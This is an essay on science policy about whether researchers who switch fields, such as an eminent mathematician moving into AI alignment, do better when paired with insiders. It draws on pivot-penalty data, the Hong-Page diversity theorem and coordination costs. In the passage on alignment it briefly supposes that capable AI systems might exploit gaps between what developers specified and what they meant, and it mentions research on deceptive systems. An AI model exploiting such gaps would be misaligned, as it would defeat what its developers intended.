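# Pairing Researchers Who Change Field with Experts in the New Field

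## Field switchers, insiders and the question for AI alignment

Researchers with a record in one field sometimes move to another. They bring methods that the new field may lack, but they don't have its background knowledge, its contacts or a sense of which problems matter. A common remedy is to pair them with someone who knows the field. Economists, sociologists and information scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence relevant to whether this helps, though few of them studied exactly that question.

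The question has a practical form in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Suppose an eminent mathematician tells a funder that she would like to work on alignment. She has thirty years of geometry behind her and has never trained a neural network. The funder has a fixed sum and could spend it in four ways:

1. The mathematician works alone and picks her own problem.
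2. She works as the equal partner of an experienced alignment researcher.
3. She joins a team that an experienced alignment researcher leads, and works on the team's problem.
4. The funder turns her down and pays for another experienced alignment researcher instead.

The option of turning the mathematician down is easy to forget, but it changes what counts as success. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the mathematician alone would produce one useful paper in three years, the alignment researcher alone would produce four, and the two as partners would produce four between them. The partnership produces three more papers than the mathematician would alone, but one fewer than the two would produce separately. Evidence that newcomers do better with a partner therefore doesn't yet show that the partner's time was well spent. Part of that time goes on coordination cost, the time and output that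 people lose to communicating, agreeing and dividing the work.

### Why alignment researchers want outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee. This is hard because developers train a modern system until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the measure never quite captures what they wanted. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, described two possibilities without claiming to know which is true. Capable systems might exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, in which case alignment is a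 security problem and needs guarantees against the worst case. Or training might tolerate some error, in which case the job is to find conditions under which a system settles into good behaviour.

He argues for bringing in other disciplines because a new angle is more likely to succeed in alignment than in a mature field. People have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, most of them into a handful of approaches. He points to theoretical computer science, where a small number of ideas made public-key cryptography possible. The argument is reasonable, but its examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a list of the clever framings that failed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had already made a similar appeal in 2019, arguing that many uncertainties about alignment concern human reasoning and bias, and that only experiments with people could settle them.

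A graduate student in economics can also bring ideas from economics to alignment, and costs less than an eminent economist, so the need for new ideas is not quite a reason to recruit eminent people. An established scientist might add seniority, which the field lacks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, found strong pipelines for young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them. But a senior scientist who is new to alignment cannot mentor anyone in it at first, and if experienced alignment researchers are scarce, it will also be hard to find one to pair her with.

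Irving concedes that the field can frustrate scientists from mature disciplines, because its core concepts are fuzzy and still being defined. He wants alignment researchers to write down problems clearly, in the languages of the disciplines they hope to attract. If this worked, it would take less effort than giving each newcomer a partner, since an insider can write a problem down once for many newcomers to read. Others provide partners directly. PIBBSS, for example, has a six-week residency that places mathematicians with mentors.

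Funders already face the choice. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with other backers, offers grants of up to £1 million and seeks contributions from fields as far apart as cognitive science and information theory. According to the Institute, the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications and led to 60 grants.

### Who counts as a switcher and who as an insider

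A field switcher is a researcher who starts working outside the field where they built their record. A domain insider is a researcher with a record of work in the field the switcher enters. Pairing is sustained joint work in which the two share in choosing the problem, doing the research or judging the results. They can be equal partners, or the switcher can join the insider's team, as long as the switcher has a real share in at least one of these tasks. Occasional phone calls do not count as pairing, nor does authorship given in return for a dataset.

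The mathematician is a senior recruit, meaning a switcher who already has an established record elsewhere, but much of the evidence concerns people early in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), for example, studied applicants to PhD programmes and found that changing discipline lowered the chance of admission by about one percentage point and slowed or prevented graduation for some of those who got in. A senior recruit doesn't face an admissions committee, but she has more existing knowledge that could lose its value.

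In alignment, it is not obvious who the insiders are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language conferences and found two camps that disagree about what alignment means. One worries about deceptive or very capable systems, and the other about present harms and social bias. The network's homophily, roughly the share of links that stay within a camp, was 83.1%. Only a handful of people connected the two camps, so a veteran of one may be a poor guide to the other.

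Studies in this area also conflate a person who changes field, a team that mixes fields and a paper that cites several fields. Each can occur without the other two. A physicist who moves into biology may write biology papers with ordinary biology references. A statistician and a cardiologist who have worked together for twenty years are a mixed team, though neither has changed field. A historian of physics can cite two fields in every paper without having a co-author or ever changing field.

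Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, distinguish these better than most. They score a scientist's career by how unusual its mix of journals and conferences is, and a team by how unusual the mix of its members' careers is. They also score what they call expeditions, in which researchers from one field publish to the audience of a distant one. None of these scores measures pairing. A team can score as surprising without including anyone from the field it is writing for. And because the expedition score averages each author's distance from the place of publication, adding an insider lowers the score even if the switcher's own distance stays the same.

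Researchers also disagree about whether fields are better combined by one person or by several. *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* (2023) argues for one person, and for teams of broad thinkers over teams of specialists. If that is right, a recruit who slowly learns the new field may end up more useful than one who relies on a partner and never learns it.

### How far has someone moved?

Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research*, put a number on this, which they call pivot size. They list the journals that a researcher's papers cited over the previous three years and count the citations to each. They do the same for the new paper. Each list of counts is a vector, and pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two:

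pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a holds the old counts, b holds the new ones, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An invented example with three journals shows how the formula works.

| References to | Physics journal | Mathematics journal | Machine-learning journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers (a) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| New paper (b) | 3 | 0 | 4 |

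Multiplying the counts journal by journal and adding the products gives a · b = 8 × 3 + 6 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 24. The length of a is √(64 + 36) = 10 and the length of b is √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity is therefore 24/(10 × 5) = 0.48, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the new paper had cited only the machine-learning journal, the pivot size would have been 1. If it had cited only the physics and mathematics journals, in the old proportion of 8 to 6, the pivot size would have been 0, regardless of the length of the reference list.

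Hill and colleagues illustrate the scale with three authors who published on COVID-19 in 2020. One had already worked on coronaviruses and scored 0.18. Another had worked on vaccines and immune responses for other viruses and scored 0.51. The third had worked on the statistics of crime, turned to forecasting the epidemic, and scored 0.95. Hill and colleagues call this a large jump from unrelated topics, which seems a little strong, since one of that author's earlier papers dealt with viral processes on networks. The measure tracks a change of literature, so a mathematician can score high while still using most of the same mathematics.

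Researchers can have a middling pivot size without changing field. Pivot size averages about 0.7 when authors enter one of 22 broad fields that is new to them, and about 0.5 when they do not. It is calculated from journals, and the data include 40,225 of them, so researchers often move between journals within a field. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025), an anonymous review, criticizes the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues did repeat the calculation with 154 fields in place of journals. Only 5% of papers then scored above 0.5, but there was still a pivot penalty, the fall in a work's impact as its pivot size rises.

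Two features of the measure make it harder to use for the question about alignment. First, computer scientists publish heavily in conference proceedings, and databases list each year's proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who previously cited only the 2022 volume of a conference and now cites only the 2024 volume would score a full 1 without having changed field. Hill and colleagues suspect that this distorts results in a few small computing fields, though the larger ones follow the general pattern. Second, when Hill and colleagues analyse whole papers, they use the authors' mean pivot size. A recruit at 0.9 and an insider at 0.1 average 0.5, the same as two people who have each moved moderately far, so the average doesn't show the pairing.

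### Impact, novelty and interdisciplinarity

Most studies judge impact by whether a work becomes a hit paper, one of the most cited of its year or field, but the threshold varies. Hill and colleagues use the top 5% of papers from the same field and year, while Shi and Evans use the top 10% of papers from the same year, so a hit in one study may not count as one in the other.

Novelty usually means an atypical combination, a pair of sources (typically journals) that authors cite together far less often than chance would predict. The standard calculation takes the number of times each pair of journals in a reference list appears together across science, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. A negative score marks an unusual pair. Hill and colleagues count a paper as highly novel if the tenth percentile of its scores falls below zero.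 They measure conventionality, or how commonly a paper's sources appear together, by the median score. A paper can be both highly novel and highly conventional if most of its pairs are common and a few are unusual.

Shi and Evans separate novelty of content, which they measure by keywords, from novelty of context, which they measure by cited journals. The two hardly correlate. For example, a famous program for searching protein and DNA databases drew on an unusual set of journals, placing it in the 97th percentile for novelty of context, but its biological content was only in the 15th percentile for novelty.

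Interdisciplinarity is harder to measure. A paper is usually considered interdisciplinary if it draws on several fields (diversity) and connects them (coherence). Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, applied 16 measures to 224 subject categories and found that supposed measures of the same thing gave surprisingly different results. They reasonably concluded that policymakers should treat all such measures with much caution. Interdisciplinary work is also not necessarily novel. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which has combined physics with chemistry and engineering for so long that the combination is no longer surprising.

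### The trouble with citations

Researchers rely on citations partly because they have nothing better. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) points out that funders almost never have independent reviewers reassess individual projects after the money has been spent.

The best evidence on how well citations indicate research quality comes from Britain's national research assessment, in which expert panels score work for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared those scores with citations for 87,739 articles. The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and no field had a citation count above which every article was excellent. Some of the mismatch between scores and citations comes from the panels' scoring, since each assessor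 had about a year to read about 370 outputs, many outside their specialism.

In machine learning, the field nearest to alignment, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between reviewers' scores and citations for 126 papers, all with at least one citation. It also reports an earlier result, a correlation of only 0.17 among papers that a conference had accepted as posters. Citations seem to help distinguish good papers from bad ones, but seem much less useful for ranking the decent ones.

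Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, distinguish random scatter in what people cite from systematic error. Scatter is common; in a survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues that they quote, 54% of 17,154 citations had little or no influence on the authors who made them. Over millions of papers, scatter mostly averages out, but systematic error does not, and here it could favour pairing in particular. An insider's friends and former students in the field will notice a joint paper but might never come across the same paper by the mathematician alone, so the pair would collect more citations for work of equal quality. Fame has a similar effect. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts citation counts for authors' earlier reach to separate fame from quality, and any comparison of an eminent recruit with an ordinary insider would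 need the same correction.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that alignment researchers often post papers online quickly and skip peer review, so a database of journals gives a partial picture of the field. Citations are also not the funder's goal. She wants AI systems that do what people intend, and a proof that some popular method of overseeing them will never work could be an important step towards that. But such a proof might lead most researchers to leave that line of work, so few would remain to cite it.

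## Theoretical arguments for and against pairing

A researcher who changes field and an expert in the new field could help each other in two ways. They could divide up the knowledge they need, so that neither has to learn everything. Or they could work on the same problem and get each other unstuck, because they think differently. A funder has to weigh either benefit against what the expert would otherwise have done with the time, and against the risk that the expert talks the newcomer out of their best ideas.

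### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Jones (2009) starts from the fact that innovators have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. If knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn. People can respond by studying longer or mastering a narrower area, but both leave them less able to innovate alone. They therefore rely more on teams, and Jones expects economic growth to suffer.

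The case for pairing gets stronger as knowledge grows, as an invented example shows. Suppose a problem needs two fields, each field takes five years to learn, and a career lasts 40 years. Two people who each learn both fields have 60 years left for research between them. Two specialists who learn one field each have 70, so they still have more research time if they lose less than about 14% of it to coordination. If each field takes 12 years to learn, two people who each learn both have only 32 years left. Two specialists have 56, and could lose up to about 43% of that to coordination and still have as much research time.

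A senior recruit has already learned one field, but she has fewer years left to use a second. For a 58-year-old mathematician who plans to retire at 70, five years of study would take up over 40% of her remaining career.

This argument is weaker for alignment than for, say, particle physics, because alignment is a young field and there is less to learn. The mathematician would also need some machine learning, but she could probably get through the most important alignment papers fairly quickly. If an insider still helps her a great deal, it is probably with something that isn't in the papers.

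### What isn't in the papers

Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice but have not written down, or cannot. An alignment researcher may know things that no one has published, for example that an impressive result came from a bug, or that researchers gave up on some method three years ago.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguishes two kinds of expertise that help show what a newcomer lacks. Contributory expertise is enough skill and tacit knowledge to take part fully in an activity, according to a 2008 American Scientist review of their later book. The standard example is doing experiments in a specialized science. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. The idea draws heavily on Collins's long study of physicists who look for gravitational waves.

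Collins and Evans also describe several lesser kinds of knowledge, including primary source knowledge, which people get by reading a field's own literature. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their book, people with this kind of knowledge may still not know what is important to the field. Similarly, a mathematician who has read a hundred alignment papers on her own may not know which ten of them alignment researchers take seriously.

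Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with what Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* calls the Imitation Game. A practitioner questions two hidden people, one a fellow practitioner and the other pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart.

The distinction between contributory and interactional expertise supports the case for pairing because a switcher with a partner needs to learn less. Working alone, the mathematician needs contributory expertise in alignment. With a partner who already has it, she needs only enough interactional expertise to follow the discussion and see where geometry might be useful. The partner also needs to be able to talk about geometry, because an alignment researcher who can't follow the mathematician's explanations won't be able to use her ideas.

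But people pick up interactional expertise by spending time among practitioners, and one partner may not be the best way to do this. A desk in a busy laboratory might work better, since the mathematician would hear several people's biases instead of one person's. *On interactional expertise* also objects that Collins stretches the concept to put activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. If people with such different degrees of understanding can all qualify, fluent conversation is weak evidence that the mathematician could judge a research plan.

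### Getting each other unstuck

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) makes the best-known formal argument for mixing people who think differently. Its model has a finite set of possible solutions to a problem. A function V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and exactly one solution has the value 1. A problem solver is a rule that maps each starting solution to the solution where that solver would stop searching. A group can work as a relay, in which each member starts from the solution where the previous one stopped, until no member can improve on the current solution.

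Hong and Page assume that:

- no solver ever moves to a worse solution, and repeating her own search from where she stopped gets her no further;
- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it;
- one solver has a higher average score than any other.

They then draw solvers at random from the pool, allowing any number of copies of each. They prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ < N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better than the best N₁ from a separate draw of N. A large enough random group will include someone who can move on from every sticking point, so it reaches the best solution. But if N is large enough, the best N₁ solvers are all copies of the single best one, so they all get stuck in the same places.

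A small example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this. Here the best solver is an insider and the other two are newcomers, a geometer and a statistician.

| Starting idea | Value | Insider stops at | Geometer stops at | Statistician stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
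| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, the insider scores 0.75 alone and each newcomer scores about 0.69. But the insider and the geometer together always reach d. If they start at a, the insider gets to b, the geometer gets from b to c, and the insider gets from c to d. The insider and the statistician together score only 0.75, no better than the insider alone. So the newcomers have identical records and are worth very different amounts as partners. (Romaniega writes that a group can't outperform the insider here without including her, but the two newcomers together average about 0.81.)

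Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this kind of benefit superadditivity, because the gain comes from combining people's tools, whereas a portfolio only spreads risk. If pairing works this way, a funder choosing between recruits should ask where alignment researchers keep getting stuck and who might get past that point. A recruit's list of prizes won't help much with this. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, a later paper in the same tradition, gives conditions under which two people will solve a problem that neither could solve alone. It also warns that a team of any size may fail if its members aren't creative enough.

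### Thompson's criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because Hong and Page did not rule out ties. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck below the best solution. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the assumptions then guarantee that everyone together always succeeds and that nobody alone always does, so it is unsurprising that the group does better than any one solver.

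Thompson illustrates the role of the copies with a die whose six faces represent six solvers. Choosing a random group by throwing the die 50 times will almost certainly include all six. Throwing it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results will almost certainly give 50 copies of the best solver. The comparison is therefore between six different solvers and one, and Thompson points out that no employer chooses 50 people from six applicants.

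The funder could turn the mathematician down and hire another alignment researcher. The theorem can't show that the mathematician is the better choice, because under its assumptions a second copy of the same insider repeats the same search and adds nothing. Romaniega remarks that by this logic 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no better than one. Real insiders divide up the work, and they don't all think alike.

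Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, are less critical of the proof, which they accept as valid. But they call the result a relatively weak existence claim about large numbers of solvers, and say that nobody can responsibly infer from it how to put together a real team. This seems right, so the argument depends mostly on Hong and Page's simulation.

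In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step lengths, each between 1 and 12, and moves forward by one of them whenever that takes it to a higher value. Over 50 trials, the ten individually best solvers averaged 92.56 as a group, while ten random solvers averaged 94.53. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she picked groups to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median random group.

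In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) picked groups whose members covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups beat the random ones. So variety does help, though Hong and Page measured it badly. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half of cases the random group had all twelve step lengths between its members, so it won largely by trying every step length. Ten people can do that, but a pair has at most six step lengths between them.

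Grim and colleagues also object that the best solvers in the simulation aren't experts in any useful sense. Because the values are random, a solver's success on one circle doesn't predict its success on the next. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in value, skill carried over between circles, and groups of top performers scored slightly higher than random groups (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). With a wider choice of step lengths, the random groups did better again. Smaller groups favoured the top performers, and Reijula and Kuorikoski likewise found that ability mattered most in small groups with simple tasks.

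The simulations are, if anything, discouraging, because a pair is a very small group. But the funder would be pairing an insider who is already good with a recruit chosen for what she can contribute, rather than picking two people at random. The example of the geometer shows how such a pairing could succeed.

### Recognizing a better idea

Even if Thompson is right about everything, two people who get stuck in different places can still help each other. But this assumes that everyone can recognize a better solution when they see it, since all the solvers in the model share the same V and none of them ever moves to a worse solution. This assumption has had less attention than the copies. Romaniega states it clearly but does not press the point, on the grounds that every model idealizes something.

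This is a lot to assume of a newcomer. Suppose the geometer mistakenly thinks a is better than d. She and the insider work their way from a to d as before, but she takes d for a mistake, so they go back to a and start again, and they never finish. If the insider has the final say over every move, the geometer still supplies the step from b to c, but the insider refuses to leave d, and the pair succeeds every time. This may be the best theoretical argument for pairing, since it gives the insider a job that the newcomer can't do for herself.

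However, the insider's judgement has to be sound. If she mistakenly thinks c is worse than b, she rejects the only useful thing the geometer can offer, and the pair scores 0.75, the same as she would have scored alone.

How much a newcomer needs an expert's judgment depends on how easily people can check results. A mathematician who enters a new branch of mathematics can at least tell whether her proof is correct, even if she can't tell whether anyone will care. In alignment, a correct theorem might have no bearing on how real systems behave, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, claims that eminent recruits could not tell good work from bad. The split between the field's two camps suggests that insiders also disagree about which work is valuable. A partner from one camp might pass over an idea that a partner from the other would pursue.

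Hong and Page acknowledge that they left out communication and learning. People who represent a problem in different ways may struggle to understand each other's solutions, so they suggest that firms hire people who represent problems in similar ways but search for solutions differently. On this view, the mathematician might do better with an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science than with one who has spent ten years running experiments.

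### Steering

An insider can also do harm through the problems they suggest. Someone who has spent years on a field's standard problems will naturally suggest one of them, and the newcomer has little basis for declining. She might then spend three years doing competent work that an ordinary alignment researcher could have done.

Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, offers a formal model of something similar, though it concerns voters and not researchers. Each voter has a private opinion about which options are right, but follows an opinion leader instead with probability π. On average, voters' private opinions favour the right option over any wrong one by a margin Δp. Karge compares a group whose margin is larger by λ with a group whose members follow the leader less often, by ε. The more independent group has the better guaranteed chance of choosing correctly when

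ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (Δp + 1)

If π = 0.2, Δp = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.057. So cutting deference from 20% to about 14% helps as much as raising the margin from 40 to 50 percentage points.

That makes independence seem to have little downside, but the formula describes a worst case in which the leader approves only wrong options. If the insider is usually right, the mathematician should usually listen to her. Most unfamiliar ideas are bad, often for reasons that insiders know, and a funder who pays for an insider's time is partly paying for her to point this out. But an insider who can spot a known dead end may still be badly placed to judge a question that nobody in her field has asked. This is a reason to let the mathematician choose the problem and have the insider criticize the results, at least at first.

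### What the insider's time costs

Field experiments have measured some of the burden of coordination, but simple arithmetic is enough to show why an insider's time matters. The figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that an insider alone produces 1 unit of useful research a year and a switcher alone produces 0.4, so that they produce 1.4 between them. If pairing takes 30% of the insider's time, she still produces 0.7 units on her own projects. The work with the switcher must then produce more than 0.7 units for the total to exceed 1.4. That covers the 0.4 that the switcher would have produced anyway and the 0.3 that the insider gives up:

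0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

The switcher would have to become at least 75% more productive, which is asking a lot.

The threshold depends on what would happen without the pairing. If the mathematician would have stayed in geometry, and the funder cares only about alignment, the joint work doesn't have to replace the 0.4 units and needs to produce only 0.3. If the mathematician's salary could have paid for a second insider who produces 1 unit, the joint work has to produce 1.3. Even if there is no second insider to hire, the first insider could spend the same time on a promising junior researcher.

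One insider can also advise several switchers. If each takes 30% of her time, the threshold for each stays the same and she can advise at most three. If n switchers share that 30%, the threshold for each falls to 0.4 + 0.3/n, but each also gets less help and so probably produces less. In the table below, a switcher is assumed to produce 0.8 units a year with 30% of an insider's time, 0.65 with 10% and 0.5 with 6%.

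| Switchers sharing 30% of the insider's time | Time for each | Output needed from each | Output supposed for each | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

On these figures, pairing an insider with three switchers is much better than pairing them with one, and also better than pairing them with five. The best number would be different with other figures, but if the first few hours of advice are the most valuable, as seems likely, a funder should hesitate before giving any one switcher a day and a half of an insider's week. But 6% of a working week is only two or three hours, which is closer to supervision than to pairing.

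Adding up units also hides how they are distributed. A switcher who produces nothing in 19 years out of 20 and 8 units in the other year averages 0.4 units a year. If an insider steers her towards safe projects that yield 0.8 units every year, the pair passes the break-even test, but she loses the chance of the 8-unit result. That could leave the field worse off if it needs a few new ideas more than another batch of solid papers.

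### What the data should show

If insiders help mainly by judging ideas, pairing should raise average quality most for switchers who have moved far from their old field into one where results are hard to check. It should do little for those whose work can be confirmed by a proof or a benchmark score. The burden of knowledge implies that pairing helps more in old fields with long training than in young ones. If the insider mainly contributes her contacts, joint papers should collect more citations, but experts who don't know who wrote them should not rate them higher.

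Pairing should reduce novelty when the insider chooses the problem, especially when the switcher is junior and finds it hard to object. The right comparison is with the same switcher's solo work, because a joint paper may be more novel than the insider's usual work and still much less novel than what the switcher would have written alone.

How long the benefit of pairing lasts would help show its source. If the switcher gains from an insider's judgement, the benefit should be largest in the first joint papers and mostly gone once she knows the field. If the benefit comes from dividing up knowledge, it should last as long as both partners remain specialists. If it comes from the partners thinking differently, it should fade as they learn each other's habits, and a new partner should bring some of it back.

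## Publication records of scientists who change field

Scientists who change field would have little need of a partner if they usually did well on their own. Hill and colleagues have by far the most evidence on how they do, covering 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.72 million US patents granted between 1980 and 2015. They find a large pivot penalty. When they sort the papers by pivot size into 20 equal groups, 7.4% of the papers in the group with the smallest pivots are hits (in the top 5%), compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest. For patents, the share falls from 8.0% to 3.8%.

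Part of the gap exists because different people write the two kinds of paper. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also compares each researcher's papers with the same researcher's other work. A researcher's smallest pivots are 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than their other papers, and their largest are 1.8 points less likely. The gap in this comparison is 3.9 points, down from 5.2, so about a quarter of the original gap comes from differences between people.

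The smaller gap matters more to a mathematician who is deciding whether to leave geometry. A funder choosing between her and an experienced alignment researcher should pay more attention to the larger gap, because the funder is comparing two people, one of whom would be working close to their existing field. However, an eminent mathematician is not a typical author of a large-pivot paper.

The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in 88% of them it has grown since 1970. Jones's burden of knowledge would predict this, but other changes in science since 1970 could also explain the growth.

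Hit rates also leave out papers that no journal accepts. Hill and colleagues checked what became of 1.07 million preprints posted from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, but the rate was about 35% lower for those with the largest. If the hit rate of 2.2% applies only to published work, a paper with a very large pivot starts out with a chance of about 0.65 × 2.2% = 1.4%. (The appendix to the study says that this correction lowers the rate by two-thirds, but its own formula gives about one-third.)

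Large pivots did worse relative to small ones when Hill and colleagues raised the bar for a hit from the top 10% of papers to the top 0.1%. Papers in the lowest tenth by pivot size were three to seven times as likely to clear the higher bar as papers in the highest tenth. Large pivots tend to combine sources in unusual ways, so a funder who wants a few new ideas might accept more failures in the hope of more of the rare papers that transform a field. The result is good evidence against that strategy. But even the top 0.1% contains tens of thousands of papers, so the test has little bearing on the handful that start a new field.

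Many large pivots are not changes of field, so Hill and colleagues also estimate how much entering a new broad field lowers the chance of a hit. Their estimate is about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the usual chance. They infer this from the fall in the hit rate associated with the 0.2 rise in pivot size that usually accompanies such a move. The fall is only about 1 point if one uses their figures for how a single researcher's papers vary.

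A more serious difficulty is that a large pivot need not be an attempt to change field. The data include every paper that lists a scientist as an author, so a statistician who spends an afternoon on a colleague's kidney study and is named as an author may count as having made a very large pivot. Comparing that paper with her other work doesn't solve this, since she probably saves her best ideas and most of her time for her own field. A mathematician who gives up geometry to work on alignment full time is doing something quite different.

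### Reputation or quality?

The penalty could reflect who reads the work rather than how good it is. Other geometers will read a paper because the mathematician wrote it, whereas alignment researchers may never have heard of her. If this explained the whole penalty, she would benefit more from having a known alignment researcher's name on her paper than from that researcher's help with the work.

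To see how much reputation matters, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal, and which therefore had roughly the same readers. The penalty was 26% smaller than when they compared the researcher's papers across journals. They conclude that reputation explains some of the penalty, but not most of it.

This is probably right, but a journal is a rough stand-in for an audience. If a geneticist publishes a paper about the climate in *Nature*, the people who cite it will mostly be climate scientists, who don't know her. Reputation could then account for more than 26% of the penalty. But a journal's editors hold all its papers to a similar standard, which removes part of any difference in quality and makes reputation look more important than it is.

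Patents provide evidence that depends less on personal connections. In the 2024 version, Hill and colleagues estimate a patent's value from how its owner's share price moved on the day of issue, and investors presumably don't care what an inventor's former colleagues think of her. Patents with the largest pivots were worth 29% less than those with the smallest. Papers with the largest pivots were also 43% less likely than those with the smallest to be cited by later patents.

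The penalty is much the same whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years. This is evidence against another explanation, the timing of rewards, which the reviewer for The Unjournal suggested. Readers might take longer to notice a newcomer, for example, but the penalty should then shrink as citations are counted over more years.

### Retractions and the pandemic

Researchers choose when to change field. Someone who has run out of ideas may be more likely to move, and her next paper might have been poor in any field. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people out of their old line of research.

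The study identified 164,988 researchers who had cited, but not written, at least one of 13,455 papers before journals retracted it. A retraction makes these researchers' line of work less attractive through no fault of their own. The comparison group was 162,793 researchers with similar publication rates who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

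These results are consistent with pivots leading to worse papers, but a retraction can also hurt people in other ways. They may lose a method they relied on or a year of work, and others may stop citing the whole area. The size of the effect suggests that such harms contributed. If the pivots caused the whole fall in the hit rate, a full pivot of 1 would lower it by 0.4 / 0.025 = 16 percentage points, but ordinary comparisons of a researcher's own papers give only 4 or 5. In a smaller study of 843 psychologists who built on findings that failed to replicate, the same calculation gives an impossible fall of more than 100 percentage points, though that estimate is very imprecise.

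The retractions show that losing an old line of work harms scientists, but not how much of the harm comes from moving. The moves were also very small, with a rise in pivot size about an eighth of that associated with entering a new broad field. And a mathematician who chooses alignment presumably does so because she thinks she has something to offer there, unlike someone who moves because their old topic has collapsed.

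COVID-19 drew many researchers into a new field. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers concerned it. These papers were typically further from their authors' earlier work, with a median pivot size of 0.82 that year, against 0.60 for other papers. Since citations take time to accumulate, Hill and colleagues scored each paper by how often earlier papers in its journal had become highly cited. COVID-19 papers scored higher than others overall, but those with larger pivots again scored lower. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in less successful journals than papers on other topics with median or smaller pivots. Researchers who move far from their earlier work to enter a field in high demand may therefore lose most of the benefit of entering it.

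The penalty was less widespread among COVID-19 papers, though, appearing in about 60% of fields, compared with about 90% for other papers from 2020. Some of this difference is probably noise, because many fields produced few COVID-19 papers. Newcomers may also have less to catch up on when a subject is new, which would be encouraging for people who move into alignment.

### Does seniority help?

Hill and colleagues report a slightly steeper penalty later in careers. They describe the difference as small, which is true for each extra year, but it adds up over a long career. The table shows the chances of a hit implied by their regression for papers published in 2010.

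| Years since first publication | No pivot (0) | Full pivot (1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 13.3% | 3.7% |

The older researcher loses more by changing field because she starts with a larger advantage. If both researchers move to an entirely new literature, her extra 25 years make no difference. Years since a first paper are a crude measure of eminence, but the finding is still discouraging for a funder who hopes a senior recruit's standing will carry over to her first alignment papers.

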